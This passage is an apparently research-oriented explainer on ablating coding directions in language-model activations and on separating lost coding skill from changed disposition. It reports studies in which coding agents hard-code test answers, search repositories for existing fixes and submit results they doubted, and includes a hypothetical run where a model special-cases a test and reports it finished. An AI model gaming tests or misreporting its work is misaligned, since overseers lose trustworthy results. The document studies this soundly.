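# Separating capability loss from disposition change when ablating code-related directions

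## What it means to ablate a coding direction

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Some properties of the input correspond to directions in the space of those lists, and a researcher can interfere with a property by changing the activations along its direction. Ablating a direction deletes the part of the activations that lies along it. A coding direction separates coding inputs from other inputs, and researchers ablate one to find out whether a model has a distinct way of behaving when it writes software. But the deletion can also make the model worse at programming, which changes its behavior too.

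### The residual stream and directions in it

Most language models today are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

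Inside a layer there are two additions, which Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write in roughly this form:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes one token at a time. Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a researcher can modify the sum arithmetically between two layers.

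The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, define it for refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. They run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations over each set at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. For a coding direction the two sets are coding inputs and other inputs:

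r = (mean activation on coding inputs) − (mean activation on other inputs), v = r / ‖r‖

Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives a vector v of length 1. For any activation h, the dot product vᵀh is then the component of h along v.

What such a vector represents depends on the two sets used to compute it. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) uses the same method to get directions for a particular programming language or library. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) use transcripts of a model working on programming tasks, and contrast passages in which it moves towards cheating the tests with passages in which it declines to. Because both sets come from coding sessions, the resulting vector separates cheating from declining to cheat and is not a coding direction.

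### Adding, ablating and capping

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the mean activation is (5, 5) on coding inputs and (2, 1) on other inputs. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation h = (6, 3) from a coding prompt then has a component along v of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.

Addition moves the activation a fixed distance along the direction:

h′ = h + αv

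The size of the coefficient α sets how far the activation moves along the direction, and its sign sets which way. With α = 2, h becomes (7.2, 4.6) and its component along the direction rises from 6 to 8.

Ablation removes the component, whatever its size:

h′ = h − v vᵀh

In this example, ablation subtracts 6v = (3.6, 4.8) from h, which leaves (2.4, −1.8). The component along v is zero, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

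Partial ablation removes only a fraction λ of the component:

h′ = h − λ v vᵀh

Ablation leaves (1 − λ) times the original component along v, so λ sets the strength of the intervention. A value of 0 changes nothing, 1 removes the component completely, and values above 1 reverse its sign. Dang and Ngo (2026) use the same formula in *Centered Ablation*, with s in place of λ, and note that negative values amplify the component.

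Capping removes only the excess over a threshold τ:

h′ = h − max(0, vᵀh − τ) v

With τ = 4, the activation h loses 2 units and becomes (4.8, 1.4). An activation whose component is below 4 does not change.

A second activation shows how the operations differ. Let g = (3, 1) come from a prompt about cooking, with a component of 2.6 along the coding direction.

| Operation | h = (6, 3) becomes | Component of h (was 6) | g = (3, 1) becomes | Component of g (was 2.6) |
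|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 2 | (7.2, 4.6) | 8 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Addition, α = −6 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | (−0.6, −3.8) | −3.4 |
| Ablation | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Partial ablation, λ = 0.5 | (4.2, 0.6) | 3 | (2.22, −0.04) | 1.3 |
| Capping, τ = 4 | (4.8, 1.4) | 4 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

Subtracting a fixed 6v has the same effect on h as ablation, but it pushes g's component along v far past zero. Ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v, but this still changes the activation on the cooking prompt, which only capping leaves unchanged.

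Lu and colleagues introduced capping in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for a direction that represents a chat model's default persona. They wanted to stop the component from falling too low, so their main formula has min where the one above has max, and it raises components that lie below τ. A footnote gives the max version. Meek and colleagues print both and call them cap and floor. Suppressing a coding direction requires the cap, which lowers components that lie above τ.

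The formulas also don't specify where in the model to apply them. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, but they ablate at every layer and token position, both before and after attention. If they ablated at only one layer, a later layer could put the component back. They also show that editing the weights gives the same result. They replace each matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream with W − v vᵀW and edit the biases in the same way, so that no part of the model can add anything along v.

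### Two side effects of the arithmetic

In the example, inputs unrelated to code average (2, 1), so their typical component along v is 2, not zero. Full ablation therefore pushes h below what is typical of cooking prompts or any other kind of input. The model may depend on that constant 2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains that part of a network can rely on a component that is always large, as a built-in offset, even when it carries no information about the input. Setting that component to zero takes the network outside its normal range, and the resulting damage makes it look as if the component had held something important.

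The remedy is to move the component to a typical value. Dang and Ngo write the offset version, which comes from earlier work on refusal, as

h′ = h − λ(vᵀh − c)v

where c is the mean component on the comparison set. With c = 2 and λ = 1, h goes to (3.6, −0.2), whose component is 2, the same as for an average non-coding input. For a question about coding behaviour this is arguably the more natural intervention, since it asks what the model does when its activations look ordinary along v.

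The Norm step causes the other side effect. Ablation reduces the length of h from 6.7 to 3. If the next layer rescales both versions to the same size, the part of h that survived becomes about 2.2 times as large as it would have been without ablation. Dang and Ngo derive this factor for a model's last layer as 1/√(1 − κ²) under full ablation, where κ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. The two-dimensional example greatly exaggerates the effect. If the removed component made up a tenth of the activation's length, the factor would be about 1.005. Still, removing a direction that accounts for a large share of the activations changes the relative size of everything else.

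### Why anyone ablates a coding direction

Developers train models heavily on programming tasks, often with automatic tests that decide whether an attempt earns a reward. A model could pick up habits there that it shows nowhere else. It might work for longer, treat passing the tests as the only goal, or pay less attention to side conditions in the request. This is plausible, since Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles the code they trained on.

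If such a coding mode exists, something inside the model has to switch it on, and a direction that separates coding from other inputs is an obvious candidate. Ablating that direction during a programming task tests what the model does with the mode switched off. The intervention leaves the prompt and its code in place but removes one internal signal that marks the situation as coding.

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour depends on it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) explains this logic for refusal, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the two operations in the same way. For a coding direction, we would add it on a non-coding prompt and look for coding habits, and ablate it on a coding task to see whether those habits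 are absent.

Wang and colleagues caution that a behaviour may occupy several directions, in which case removing one leaves the rest in place. So if ablation changes nothing, the coding mode may not exist, or it may lie partly in directions that weren't removed.

If a habit disappears after the direction is ablated, the habit depended on the direction. But the direction may have mattered only because the model needed it to program well, so the result alone doesn't show whether the model lost a disposition or a capability.

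### Competence and disposition

Competence is what a model can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do among the things it can do. This distinction follows *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which separates capabilities from propensities.

An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it aims at solving the task, so "when it tries" need not imply anything about a model's inner life. The phrase is needed because a single failure is weak evidence about competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from performance, which means successfully displaying it, and a model can have a capability without displaying it on a given run. For programming, the practical measure of competence is how often the model honestly solves tasks that have a solution.

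There is also a formal difference. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. Persistence fits this pattern because a model with too little of it abandons problems it could have solved, and one with too much uses its whole budget on a problem that has no solution. According to the same paper, existing tests of propensities often confuse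 them with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. Ablation makes that mistake easy to make because it can make every task harder for the model at once.

Three behaviours are at issue when researchers ablate a coding direction. Effort is how much work the model does before it stops, such as how many times it revises a failing program. Special-casing is writing code that passes particular tests without solving the general problem. Meek and colleagues give the typical case, a model that hard-codes the expected answers to faulty tests. Instruction following is whether the model keeps to the conditions in the request, such as a ban on editing the test file. Each behaviour depends on the model's skill as well as its disposition, though a developer might attribute all three to disposition alone.

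### One hard-coded answer, two explanations

Suppose a user asks for a function that converts whole numbers to Roman numerals. There are three tests: 3 should give III, 8 should give VIII, and 1994 should give MCMXCIV. The user adds that the function must work for every number and must not treat particular inputs separately.

The intact model writes a correct Roman numeral converter. With the coding direction ablated, the model writes one that only adds symbols, omitting the rule that a smaller symbol before a larger one is subtracted. The first two tests pass and the third fails. The model then inserts a line that returns MCMXCIV whenever the input is 1994. It reruns the tests, all three pass, and it reports that it has finished. The function still turns 4 into IIII. In this one run, the model has stopped early, special-cased a test and broken an instruction.

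One explanation is that ablation changed the model's disposition but left it able to write the subtraction rule. In this case, training had made the model's tendency to work towards a general solution depend on the coding direction, so without that direction the model writes whatever makes the tests pass.

The other explanation is that the model became less competent. The direction carried information that the model uses to program, and without it the model can no longer work out the rule. It tried to solve the problem properly, got stuck and patched the failing test, which the intact model also does when a problem is too hard for it. On this account, the ablation hasn't changed what the model does when it gets stuck, but it now gets stuck on easier problems.

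The transcript fits both accounts equally well, and both could be partly true. They predict different behavior on tasks the ablated model can still solve. A model that has only lost skill should solve these tasks as honestly as before, but one whose disposition has changed should sometimes special-case the tests even here.

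## How lost coding skill looks like a change of disposition

The Roman numeral example was a single run. Researchers usually report a hack rate over many runs, but this rate can be misleading in the same way. A model that fails more tasks has more chances to cheat, so its hack rate can rise even if it responds to failure as it did before.

### The hack rate as a weighted average

Let p be the share of tasks that the model can solve honestly. Let h_fail be the chance that it hacks when it cannot solve the task, and h_able the chance that it hacks when it can. Averaging over both kinds of task gives

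hack rate = (1 − p) · h_fail + p · h_able

Here p stands for competence and the two chances stand for disposition. If h_able is zero, p is the honest solve rate. Otherwise the model cheats on some tasks it could have solved, which lowers its measured honest solve rate to p(1 − h_able).

Suppose a model never hacks a task it can solve and hacks 30% of the tasks it can't. If it can solve 80% of the tasks, its hack rate is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. If ablating a coding direction cuts the share it can solve to 50% and changes nothing else, the hack rate rises to 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%, even though the model's disposition hasn't changed.

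A real change of disposition could produce the same 15%:

| Model | p | h_fail | h_able | Hack rate | Honest solves | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Has lost skill | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Hacks more often when stuck | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Hacks some tasks it can solve | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.1125 | 15% | 71% | 14% |

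The hack rate alone doesn't distinguish the three altered models. Honest outcomes help, but they can also mislead. In the last row, the drop in honest solves from 80% to 71% looks like lost skill, even though the model could still have solved all 80%. Using tasks that are certainly solvable or certainly impossible removes much of this ambiguity.

If an ablation changes several of these quantities at once, the rise splits into parts:

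change in hack rate = (p₀ − p₁)(h_fail − h_able) + (1 − p₁) · Δh_fail + p₁ · Δh_able

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the values before and after ablation, h_fail and h_able are the intact model's values, and Δ marks a change. The first term is the direct effect of lost skill. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, the whole rise. It is positive only if the intact model hacks more often on tasks it can't solve than on tasks it can. If the model hacks equally often on both, losing skill has no direct effect on the hack rate.

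### What h_fail and h_able look like in practice

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of runs and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) in 0.7%. Claude Code's rate was three times as high, but it also solved only 42.1% of the problems honestly, against 77.2% for Codex. Dividing each agent's hack rate by the share of problems it did not solve honestly gives 3.6% for Claude Code and 3.1% for Codex, so most of the difference disappears. The hack rates come from only three runs and one run, far too few to compare the agents, but they illustrate the calculation.

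The answer also depends on what counts as a hack. In another 20.7% of runs, Claude Code wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, which works for many of the tests without solving the general problem. Codex did so in 0.7% of runs. If these count as hacks, the rates per unsolved problem are 39% for Claude Code and 6% for Codex, which is still a large difference. Gabor and colleagues kept heuristic solutions in a separate category because they might be a best effort at a problem the model can't solve.

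Those divisions assume that h_able is zero, but it is sometimes far from zero. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models fix problems in real software repositories. Under standard instructions, the models tried to retrieve an existing fix, for example from the web or the repository's history, in 55.5% to 91.0% of runs. Adding an instruction to build the solution independently cut this to between 0.9% and 14.2%.

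Without network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted a shortcut in 91.0% of runs on one benchmark. With the added instruction, it attempted one in 13.2% of runs, and its solve rate went from 76.9% to 79.0%. It solved the task without a shortcut in about 72% of the instructed runs. Inability can therefore explain at most 28 of the original 91 percentage points, so h_able is at least 0.88 under the standard instructions. If this model lost skill and p fell by 0.30, the first term of the formula could add no more than about 4 points. Whether lost skill is a serious rival explanation depends on the model and the prompt, so experimenters have to measure h_able on the intact model before ablating it.

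### Harder tasks draw more hacking

Several studies make the task harder without changing the model through steering, ablation or any other means. They are still relevant because the same tasks become harder for a model that has lost skill.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games with planted shortcuts that software detects automatically. One experiment varied the difficulty of three games across five levels, and an agent could cheat by reading a hidden file with the solution or exploiting a bug in the game's source code. Wordle allowed from six guesses down to two, Tower of Hanoi had from three disks up to seven, and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle was shuffled with from 5 random moves up to 50. Each of five models played each game ten times at each level, and the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for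 most models and games. With only ten runs per combination, the standard error is about 16 points at a true rate of 50%, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step.

A less capable model may also trigger a planted bug in the games by accident, as Roth and colleagues point out, and this weakness matters for ablation. In their Tower of Hanoi, the bug allows a larger disk to go on top of a smaller one. A model that has lost track of the rules might make that move without trying to cheat, and the detector would still count it as a hack.

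*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks closer to software work, in which agents clean data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct files. Each task has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and stricter checks, but the same available shortcuts. All 13 models hacked more on the hard variants. The hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The smallest increases are not statistically significant on their own, but the consistent increase across models is.

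These numbers don't fit the simplest version of the formula very well. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had similar overall success rates, 79.5% and 81.2%. If h_able were zero for both and the hard variants reduced p by similar amounts, their hack rates should have grown by similar factors. Instead, GPT-4o's grew 4.6-fold and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 1.6-fold. This may be because DeepSeek-R1-Zero also hacks tasks it can solve, so difficulty affects its hack rate less. Thaman describes a clear case of this kind of hack in another model, o3, which copied answers from a metadata file in two tool calls when solving the task honestly took about eight. When o3 couldn't access that file, it solved the task honestly.

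*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models on 20 real problems from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Each model tried each problem three times in a sandbox from which Gui had removed every trace of the real fix. The study recorded when models searched for the fix in the repository's history, its raw storage or the rest of the disk. No model searched for the fix on two of the tasks, correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a description of an image format. Seven of the eight searched for it on a task about debug information in LLVM. The models usually began by working honestly and started searching when they got stuck.

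Gui measures difficulty only indirectly, by how much the reward varies between repeated attempts. This picks out tasks that models sometimes solve, but the reward for a task that no model ever solves would vary little, so the task would look easy. The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline on the 20 tasks, and the model's only flagged action was searching the installed packages, which is ordinary engineering for the build problem it was working on. Unless the model solved nearly every task, its h_fail must be close to zero, and a loss of skill would hardly change the hack rate of a model like that.

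Some measures of hacking go up when skill goes down, even if the model never cheats. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) defines hacking as the pass rate on visible tests, which check features one at a time, minus the pass rate on hidden tests, which combine them. This gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size and is larger for weaker models. One agent did cheat, with a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But a model that honestly builds each feature and fails to make them work together also gets a positive score. A wider gap after an ablation would therefore be poor evidence of a change in disposition unless someone also read the code.

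### Why h_fail can rise with difficulty

The formula uses the same chance of hacking for every failure, but that chance may differ between problems the model nearly solves and problems it cannot start.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to h_fail, though in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counts a solution as hacked if the model guesses or searches for the answer where the problem calls for a derivation. Among problems a model didn't solve cleanly, the share it hacked ranged from 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64% for GPT-4.1, and this share correlated with accuracy at −0.86 across models. GPT-4.1 hacked 60.4% of all problems and solved 5.7% cleanly. With Gemini's h_fail, it would have hacked fewer than 23%. Gemini hacked 14.1%, so most of the gap between the two models comes from what they do when they fail rather than how often they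 fail. An h_fail measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Because the models were trained differently, the comparison doesn't show that losing skill raises h_fail.

There is a simple way for h_fail to rise without any change in disposition. Suppose that after every failed attempt the model has a fixed chance c of turning to a shortcut. After n failed attempts,

h_fail = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

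With c = 0.05, h_fail is 0.30 after seven failed attempts and 0.51 after fourteen. If an ablated model can solve half the tasks and makes fourteen failed attempts instead of seven on each of the rest, its hack rate is 26%, compared with 15% in the earlier example, even though it reacts to each failure the same way as before.

The effort an honest solution takes also matters. In Thaman's benchmark, successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones, while the shortcuts took the same effort on both. A model with a fixed habit of taking a shortcut whenever it saves enough work would therefore take more of them on the hard variants. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that a representation of the task as going badly grows stronger in the activations before a hack, which is consistent with this account.

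Dividing the hack rate by the share of unsolved tasks, as in the EvilGenie example, corrects for the model failing more often, but not for its failed attempts being worse.

### When incompetence hides hacking

Cheating also takes skill, because a model has to do some work on the task before it can find a shortcut, understand it and carry it out. Losing skill can therefore lower the hack rate and make a model look more honest than it is.

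Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to improve small machine-learning programs. Each of the three tasks contains an optional shortcut that raises the score on the public test data and fails on hidden data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest hack rate, 20.8%, against an average of 57.1%. But in 99 of its 178 runs it logged no experiment. Among the other 79 runs the hack rate was 46.8%, close to the 50.0% of GPT-5.4. The two figures for Kimi are related by

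hack rate = (share of runs with any work) × (hack rate in those runs) = 0.444 × 0.468 = 0.208

Kimi may not be responsible for the missing work, because Prasad and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had engaged little or the company serving the model had returned empty or cut-off responses. Either way, a run with no work isn't evidence of honesty. In a small follow-up, they asked agents to record a judgement on the validity of every experiment. Kimi then logged experiments in all 17 runs, and the judges found hacking in 12 of them, compared with 5 of the 17 matching runs under the earlier prompt. This increase doesn't show that reflecting on validity makes Kimi cheat, because it may come from Kimi logging more work for the judges to assess.

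The two errors can cancel. Suppose the ablated model from the first example, with its hack rate of 15%, also produces nothing in 60% of runs. The overall rate is then 0.40 × 15% = 6%, the same as for the intact model, and the experimenter sees no effect. Counting only the runs with some output would recover the 15%, but the damaged model may get started only on easier tasks, which could bias the comparison.

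Partial damage to coding skill can also look like a change of disposition. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle solution file at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when they knew where it was and in none at any other level. An ablation that made a model slightly worse at exploring directories could produce a drop that large without making it more reluctant to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less hacking on difficult programming problems than on simple ones, the opposite of Thaman's result, and suggests that the hacks were harder to carry out. A steered agent that stops noticing failed tests would also stop patching them.

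It therefore matters whether a study counts attempted hacks or only successful ones. In *EvilGenie*, some of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests. In Ren and colleagues' study, only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks led to a correct answer, so counting only successful hacks would miss most of its attempts.

### Stopping early

If a model makes fewer attempts after ablation, it may have become less persistent, or it may be right to stop because further work is useless. Suppose a model continues as long as the next attempt has at least a 5% chance of success. If ablation lowers that chance from 20% to 3% on some task, the ablated model stops where the intact one would continue, even though both follow the same rule.

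Ren and colleagues' data include both kinds of giving up, on problems the models could have solved properly and on problems they couldn't. The researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that a problem couldn't be solved rigorously. Under the strictest version of the prompt, the models gave up on 22.5% of problems, but the share they solved cleanly fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. So on balance, they mostly gave up on problems they wouldn't have solved properly anyway. In physics, they gave up on 9.6%, and clean solutions fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, which means they could have solved many of those problems properly.

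In one BaitBench task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest program can reliably beat 50% accuracy. The right response is to stop and report that there is nothing to learn, but the instructions told agents to keep experimenting until their time ran out. An agent that stopped early would have been right about the task but would have broken an instruction, and it would have looked lazy if judged only by how many experiments it ran.

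More effort does not always produce better work. In SpecBench, the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests persisted as agents kept revising their programs, and the largest gaps often widened. To show that ablation made a model less persistent, an experimenter would need cases where the model stopped but would have succeeded if it had continued.

### Broken instructions

A model follows an instruction only if it understands it, remembers it when it matters, is able to carry it out and then does so. The compliance rate is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. If the first three are 0.95 each and the last is 0.98, the model complies 84% of the time. If ablation lowers the first three to 0.85 each and leaves the last unchanged, compliance drops to 60%. The model would look much less obedient, even though it would be just as likely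 to follow an instruction that it understood, remembered and could carry out.

Some instructions take much more skill to follow than others. In the Roman numeral example, a model that can't work out the subtraction rule can't write a function that works for every number, however willing it is. But it can still obey the ban on special-casing particular inputs by leaving the test for 1994 failing and saying so. Breaking the ban is therefore better evidence about disposition than failing to write a general function, provided the model understood the ban.

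A model's own writing sometimes shows that it recognized a problem with its method. In half of the BaitBench runs, the prompt explicitly warned against relying on leaked or duplicated data, which lowered the hack rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Prasad and colleagues compared what agents wrote in pairs of runs where they hacked both with and without the warning. The warning raised the share that openly questioned the validity of their method from 9.7% to 26.5%, but these agents still submitted the result. Neither misreading nor inability is likely to explain those runs, because the agents had voiced their doubts and could always have complied by submitting an ordinary model with a worse score. Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret because, in 16 of the 34 runs that both judges classed as hacking, its writing contained no sign that it had noticed the shortcut.

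## Finding the coding direction and choosing how to remove it

How much skill an ablation destroys depends on how the experimenter found the direction. A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between two sets of inputs. If one set calls for more programming knowledge than the other, the direction will encode some of that knowledge, and removing it will make the model worse at programming.

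Three contrasts could supply the direction. For the Roman numeral converter, they would look like this:

| Contrast | One set | Other set | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against prose | Source code of a converter | An article about Roman numerals | Syntax, vocabulary and the knowledge needed to continue each text |
| Agentic coding against chat | A request for the converter, with a repository, tools and a test file | The same request and tests in a chat message | Tools, length and format of the prompt |
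| Correct against incorrect code | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that fail | Difficulty of the problem |

Comparing code with prose, or agentic coding with chat, varies the context and so gives a coding direction. Comparing correct with incorrect code keeps the context fixed and varies success, so it gives a skill direction, which an experimenter would want to keep out of the ablation.

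### Code against prose

This contrast needs only a pile of source code and a pile of ordinary text. It goes back at least to van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, who wanted to weaken a model's coding skill while sparing its other abilities. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, on 5,000 samples each of code and text and averaged the activations at the last token of each sample. Then they steered the model by subtracting the code average and adding the text average:

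h′ = h + α(text average − code average)

With α = 1, this moves the average code activation exactly onto the average text activation. They tried many strengths, one layer at a time, and measured how often the model's top next-token guess was right on 500,000 tokens each of text and code.

With mild steering, the model lost 10% of its accuracy on code and 3% on text. With stronger steering at layer 15, it lost 40% on code and 20% on text. As a control, van der Weij and colleagues shuffled the entries of each vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The shuffled vectors had about the same effect as the real vectors from the less effective layers, so steering at those layers was hardly more selective than steering in an arbitrary direction with a vector of the same length. At the first layer, steering against code had the opposite of the intended effect.

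The 10% loss was the goal of that study, but it would be an unwanted side effect in an experiment on disposition. It could be serious, because a single wrong token can break a program. The study didn't test whether the model could still solve programming problems, and it didn't measure hacking.

A random-direction control for ablation is fair only if it changes the activations by as much as the coding ablation does. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any given activation has only a small component along a random direction, so removing that component does almost nothing.

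Researchers later looked for programming skill in individual neurons rather than in directions. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes on the way to its output. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, scored neurons by how active they were on each of five programming languages and how strongly the model's prediction error depended on them. They then set the top-scoring neurons to zero and counted the problems the model solved in at least one of three tries.

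In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 315 neurons specific to the language Go cut the share of Go problems solved from 34.8% to 4.3%. Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%, and zeroing 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9%. Zeroing 12,087 neurons that matter for all five languages, less than 1% of the total, left the model unable to solve any problem in any of them. Zeroing random sets of that size cut the scores by 54% to 77%, so removing any set that large would have caused part of the collapse.

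These results are about neurons rather than coding directions, but they suggest a problem for the code-against-prose contrast. Averaging over code in many languages cancels much of what is specific to Go or Python and keeps what the languages share. If directions behave like neurons here, removing that shared part would damage the model most.

Yin and colleagues also show that neurons can be active on code without being useful for it. Zeroing C++ neurons chosen only for how selectively they were active lowered the C++ score by 3.6%. Zeroing a similar number, chosen also for their effect on prediction error, lowered it by 85.9%. A difference in means measures only activity, so it can miss what the model relies on and pick up features that merely accompany code. Dang and Ngo found a similar mismatch for refusal, where the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was the least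 effective one to ablate.

The prose side of the contrast is probably easier to remove safely. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to English and to 11 programming languages, choosing them by activity alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing English neurons had little effect on the model's ability to predict code. They had trouble isolating neurons for C# and Java, and removing the ones they chose affected other programming languages almost as much. In CodeLlama 7B, a Llama 2 model with further training mainly on code, English was the only language with clearly separate neurons. A code-against-prose direction mixes both kinds of content, and its code content is harder to separate from coding skill.

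### Correct against incorrect code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked directly for coding skill. They had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, attempt about 1,000 short Python problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and picked the direction that was present most often before correct programs relative to incorrect ones.

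Adding this direction fixed 4.04% of the initially incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the initially correct ones. The unsteered model solved 29.9% of the problems. If that share also holds for the problems in this test, steering towards "correct" gained about 2.8 percentage points and lost about 4.4, so the model got slightly worse overall.

Tahimic and Cheng removed the direction by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along it, and 83.6% of the previously correct programs broke. The same edit for a control direction, which doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect programs, broke 19.0%. After the coding direction was removed, the model often wrote relevant comments with no working code, or nothing at all. This suggests that the direction helps the model produce executable code, a more basic function than judging whether the code is correct.

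The label "correctness" also calls for care because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The direction therefore separates problems the model is about to solve from problems it is about to fail, which is partly a measure of difficulty. The signal is also weak. The best directions for predicting success or failure had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

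An experimenter could get a cleaner skill direction by sampling many attempts at the same problem and comparing activations from partway through honest successes with those from partway through failures. Using the same problem controls for difficulty.

This kind of direction is a poor choice to ablate when studying disposition, because removing it reliably makes the model worse at programming. It is more useful as an estimate of what the ablation should preserve.

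### The same task in two framings

To remove the coding context but keep the coding skill, an experimenter can hold the programming problem fixed and change only the situation. One version of each task gives the model a repository, a terminal and a test file, and the other puts the same request and tests into a chat message. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's for each task cancels the part that comes from the problem itself.

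Some unwanted differences remain. Agentic prompts mention tools and long procedures whatever the subject, so the direction will partly represent having tools. Non-coding tasks in the same two framings, such as planning a trip with and without a browser, make it possible to subtract that part:

r = (agentic coding − coding in chat) − (agentic non-coding − non-coding in chat)

Each term is a mean activation. The direction may still encode some of the skills that agentic coding needs and chat doesn't, such as finding files and reading test output.

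This contrast can also remove too much. If any code in the input triggers a model's coding mode, the mode is present in both framings and the subtraction cancels it. Ablating the resulting direction would then leave the mode in place, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. Contrasting code with prose would capture the mode, but also a lot of skill, so it makes sense to try both contrasts and report which one a result depends on.

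The choice of comparison matters a great deal, as Meek and colleagues' work on a hacking direction shows, although theirs is not a coding direction. They computed one vector for passages in which the model hacks and another for passages in which it declines to, each relative to the other passages in the same run. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.35, so they overlapped considerably. Meek and colleagues suggest that both partly represent reaching a decision and finishing the task. They scaled the vectors to equal length and subtracted one from the other, which cancels the shared part exactly. Comparing hacking with ordinary reasoning would have kept the shared part, and steering along the resulting direction might have changed when the model stops thinking as well as whether it cheats.

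Experiments with prompts, not directions, provide evidence that a coding context can affect a model's disposition. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked them questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. In one condition, a system prompt told the model to fill in a code template and give its answer as a Python string.

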